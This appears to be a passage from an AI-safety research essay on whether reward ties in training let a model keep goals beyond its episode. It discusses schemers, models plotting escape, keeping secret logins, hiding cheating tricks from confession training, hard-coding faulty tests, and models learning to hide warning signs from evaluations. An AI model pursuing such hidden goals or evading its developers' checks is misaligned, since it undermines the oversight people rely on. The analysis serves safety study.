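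Thinking about the future is most likely to lower reward when developers penalize length. Suppose every attempt passes, written reasoning averages 2,000 words with a standard deviation of 400, and thinking about next month adds 20 words. By the earlier formula for detecting small differences in reward, about 3,200 attempts with the extra thinking and 3,200 without it are enough to detect the difference. Training runs typically include many more attempts than that, so a penalty on written reasoning could put real pressure on a model that deliberates about the future at every opportunity.

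The model could avoid most of this extra reasoning by deliberating once and storing the conclusion as a rule, such as "keep a copy when there's room". Carlsmith also points out that his estimate may not apply to models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or remember its result. But he warns that once a stored rule produces the rewarded behaviour, training might fix the rule in place and discard the beyond-episode goal that led to it.

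A model that hopes to escape can't store its thinking so easily, because it has to keep checking whether each apparent opportunity is real or a trap. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a state where the police constantly stage fake opportunities. Keeping an archive requires no such checking, so the effort objection is much stronger against active plotting than against a mild preference for leaving things recoverable.

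Carlsmith adds, more speculatively, that a model that cares only about some distant outcome might perform worse than one that cares about the task itself. He compares two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for bricks and the other for a payment at the end that will buy paperclips. The brick-lover may well stack better, through many small tastes and habits of attention. But a model could care about both the task and the distant outcome, and Carlsmith puts little weight on the comparison.

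### Costs that tasks share

All the tasks train the same model, so if one general disposition makes it archive on every task, losing reward on a few tasks can weaken that disposition on all of them.

Suppose archiving ties with deletion on 90% of tasks and costs 0.02 on the rest. The average cost is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Suppose too that the model always succeeds, starts out archiving 40% of the time, and faces a penalty of strength β for drifting from its reference policy. The formula for the best policy, from the discussion of how training chooses between solutions, gives these results:

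| How the model represents the preference | β | Archiving on tied tasks | Archiving on costly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each kind of task | 0.01 | 40% | 8% |
| As one shared disposition | 0.01 | 35% | 35% |
| Separately for each kind of task | 0.001 | 40% | practically 0% |
| As one shared disposition | 0.001 | 8% | 8% |

When tasks share a disposition, the tied tasks no longer fully shelter archiving from selection. At β = 0.001, archiving falls to 8% even where it loses no reward. The tied tasks also dilute the pressure against archiving, so more of it remains on the tasks where it does lower reward. With no drift penalty, any average loss of reward from archiving would eventually remove the shared disposition on every task, if training lasted long enough to detect the loss.

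A preference that acts only when options tie in reward loses no reward, so pooling doesn't affect it. It is less clear whether training would produce such a preference. Mallen and Shlegeris expect general patterns to gain more influence than piecemeal ones, for much the same reason that language models learn general rules of text instead of memorising each passage. When a model enters a new environment for which it has no habit, a general motivation can still produce well-rewarded behaviour, and training then strengthens that motivation. That counts against a preference made up of hundreds of separate habits.

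But a preference for keeping options open only when this loses no reward is also general. It can apply to an unfamiliar task as long as the model can tell what the task rewards. Training might create this preference from a cruder one, since a model that loses reward by archiving under a deadline could learn not to archive under deadlines, rather than to stop archiving altogether. Models can learn to behave differently across contexts this broad. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model aimed to game its reward in coding but behaved well in chat. The pooling objection therefore seems fairly strong against a crude habit in a model that misjudges how much reward it would lose by keeping options open, and weaker against a capable model that estimates this well.

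Whether reward slack shelters beyond-episode goals also depends on how often developers train on tasks where pursuing those goals loses reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* describes a training method in which a model finishes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for confessing to any cheating. A model that wants reward for its later copies may lose reward in the confession episode by hiding a useful trick so that developers don't fix it. Coding projects with several copies of a model can have a similar effect if each copy earns reward only for its own part, because helping another copy takes time from the rewarded work. According to the post, current training seems to include little of this, but more is likely as developers train models to work together.

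### Goals that have nothing to do

If a goal never changes rewarded behaviour, training exerts no pressure to maintain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) applies this to schemers. A schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal, and stop if it doesn't". If the second half never affects behaviour during training, it might decay and leave a model that simply wants reward.

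A lack of reinforcement doesn't by itself erase a goal. *Weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, could erode it. But with a learning rate of one in a million and a decay setting of 0.1, a parameter that receives no other updates shrinks by only 0.1% over 10,000 updates. At settings like these, interference is probably the greater danger. Updates that improve the model at other things change the same parameters, and if those changes damage an idle goal, reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't correct the damage.

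The best reply to this objection is that a tie-breaking goal affects which of two equally rewarded options the model takes. It makes the model archive, and when an attempt that includes archiving succeeds while others in its group fail, the update strengthens the computations that led to the archiving. A patient schemer that behaves exactly like a reward-seeker has no comparable behavior that exercises its goal. In this respect, slack could help a beyond-episode goal by letting it influence behavior during training.

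Reward slack gives beyond-episode goals only limited help, because the update strengthens whatever caused the model to archive the files, and a plain habit can cause that just as well. The usual advantage of general motivations also doesn't apply when archiving and deleting earn the same reward. In an unfamiliar environment, a goal that prompts the model to archive earns no more than having no such goal. A successful attempt in which the model archives the files can strengthen the goal, but a successful attempt in which it deletes them also strengthens whatever caused the deletion.

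Reward slack protects the content of the goal even less. Carlsmith describes a worry he first heard from Katja Grace, that a schemer's goal could float around during training because many different goals would produce the same behavior. The same applies when actions tie on reward. A model might archive files for the sake of paperclips, stamps or its owner, and it would get a reward of 1 in each case. Training could therefore preserve the option-keeping while the purpose behind it changes or disappears. Of the four objections, this one seems to matter most for the step from habit to goal, since it applies even when nothing in training penalizes the preference.

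### Slack protects good motives too

Developers might respond by making training less tolerant of lost reward, but that can remove motives they want. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that intended motivations usually don't earn the maximum when the reward is flawed. If a model can score higher by disobeying an instruction, it earns less reward by obeying.

Suppose 3% of coding tasks include a faulty test that a model can pass only by hard-coding the expected output. An honest model that refuses to do this loses 0.03 of reward on average. The shared disposition to archive lost only 0.002, a fifteenth as much. If the largest shortfall that training leaves uncorrected drops from 0.05 to 0.01, training will remove the honesty and leave the archiving. Low slack, which Carlsmith prefers, works against scheming if scheming loses more reward than honesty does, but honesty can easily lose more when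 the reward is flawed and the preference behind the scheming reduces reward only slightly.

Deliberately breaking ties in reward has the same difficulty. A penalty for each command would discourage a model from keeping secret logins, but also from making backups that a user would appreciate.

It would be better to reduce how much reward a model loses by having the intended motives. Developers can correct faulty tests, or they can change the instructions during training to match the behaviour that earns reward. In the second method, *inoculation prompting*, developers might tell the model that hard-coding is acceptable in this exercise, so that a model that hard-codes is still following instructions. Developers can also judge models by evaluations that don't affect the reward. An evaluation could distinguish solutions that earn the same reward by checking what a model leaves behind on a server.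 Redwood Research warns that repeatedly training against the warning signs found by such evaluations could select a model that hides them.

### Teaching indifference on ties

There is also a way to discourage preferences between tied answers without making either answer earn less. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, with no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces

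loss = −log σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here x measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the reference policy. If the data includes a tied pair once in each order, the combined loss is −log σ(x) − log σ(−x), which is lowest when x = 0. Training on the tied pair therefore counteracts any shift towards either answer, whereas a tie in ordinary reinforcement learning creates no pressure to change the balance between them.

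Moya and colleagues use tied pairs to stop models from relying on irrelevant features. In their simplified equations, if the preferred answer is really better in 80% of pairs and, independently, longer in 70%, with every difference the same size, the model gives length about half as much weight as quality. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Now suppose each ordinary pair is matched with a tied pair whose answers differ only in length, with the longer answer equally often on either side. This cuts the weight on length by about half and slightly raises the weight on quality.

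The researchers also tested the method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by having it choose between two hotels for a user. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a summary of the work, explains that the training data linked useful features such as ratings to irrelevant ones such as street numbers. When the researchers removed or reversed that link, the model trained with ordinary DPO chose badly, while the model trained with tied pairs did much better.

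Developers could build similar pairs from solutions that differ only in which options they leave open. This should reduce any preference that training would otherwise add, but x = 0 means no change from the reference policy. If the reference policy already favours archiving, training on the tied pairs preserves that preference. Developers also have to think of the relevant options in advance, and a street number is much easier to vary than a model's future access to a server.

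### What option-keeping reveals about a model

Suppose a model consistently archives files when it could delete them for the same reward. A beyond-episode goal would explain this, but so would several ordinary causes.

Flexibility often increases reward within the episode. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Shutdown leaves it in one state forever, while one part of the right-hand room gives it a choice of two states to stay in. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the single state gives an average reward of 1/2, and the better of the two states gives an average of 2/3.

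Their theorem doesn't need random rewards. Suppose one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, and the agent can reach those futures only through these two choices. If a reward function makes the smaller set better, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes the larger set better. The larger set is therefore best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would remove options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. For the three-way choice above, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens a related result about shutdown. When only long-run average reward counts, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements,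 up from at least half.

In the proof, these agents optimise only their reward, with no concern for later episodes. If two solutions have exactly the same expected reward, that reward already includes any benefit from flexibility, so that benefit can't directly explain a preference between them. But a habit learned where flexibility increased reward could carry over.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearrangements reveals little about any particular agent. In the same environment, an agent that values shutdown at 3, two of the left-hand states at 2 and two of the right-hand states at 1 will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it do something else. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it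 can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Thorstad's criticism is fair as a point about prediction, and training doesn't pick reward functions by shuffling them. But the theorem is still a good explanation of option-keeping that doesn't require a beyond-episode goal. Thorstad also separates keeping options open from seeking power over people. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he cares about other things too. An archive on a second drive is very weak evidence that a model would take a drastic step to keep its options open.

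The behavior could also come from human text or deliberate training. Pre-training data contains a lot of advice to make a backup first, and developers may train models to be careful with other people's files, as OpenAI did when it rewarded coding agents for leaving a user's edits alone.

When these explanations are common, archiving is weak evidence of a beyond-episode goal. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models have such a goal, and 95% of those always archive when doing so doesn't reduce their reward. If 60% of the other models also always archive, out of habit or caution, then seeing a model archive raises the probability that it has a beyond-episode goal from 1% to only 1.6%. Seeing it archive another hundred times adds no evidence, because models that always archive would do so with or without such a goal.

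The type of option may be more informative. A login that only the model knows about is useful to the model, unlike a backup on the owner's drive, which is useful to the owner. But people often keep access they no longer need out of laziness, and a model could have learned that habit from them too.

### Identical behaviour, different insides

Two models can also behave identically throughout training and still differ in ways that matter later. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 small networks to drive a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks learned from the same expert's decisions but started from different random parameters. Using software that computes every situation a policy can reach, the researchers found that 82 of the networks completed the five jobs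 with certainty and behaved identically while doing so.

Many of the 82 networks differed internally in which inputs affected their decisions most. Some were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse. Gross and colleagues took five networks with different sensitivity rankings and gave them seven jobs instead of five. Two of the networks always failed, one succeeded 18% of the time, one 94% and one every time.

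The networks learned by imitation, not from reward, and sensitivity to fuel isn't a motive. But the experiment shows that networks can agree completely on the training task and still behave differently on a longer one. Similarly, a model that archives for its owner and one that archives for itself could behave identically until the owner first asks for the archive to be deleted.

Finding that occasion by observation can be slow. Shihab and colleagues prove that telling equally rewarded policies apart can take about as many queries as there are candidates, where each query checks what the policy does in one situation. This holds when each query can distinguish only a few candidates from the rest, as when every policy acts normally except in one unusual situation of its own. If a typical query splits the candidates into large groups instead, even a very large set can be searched with few queries.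 Models that archive for different reasons may be closer to the hard case, because their reasons would lead them to act alike in most situations.
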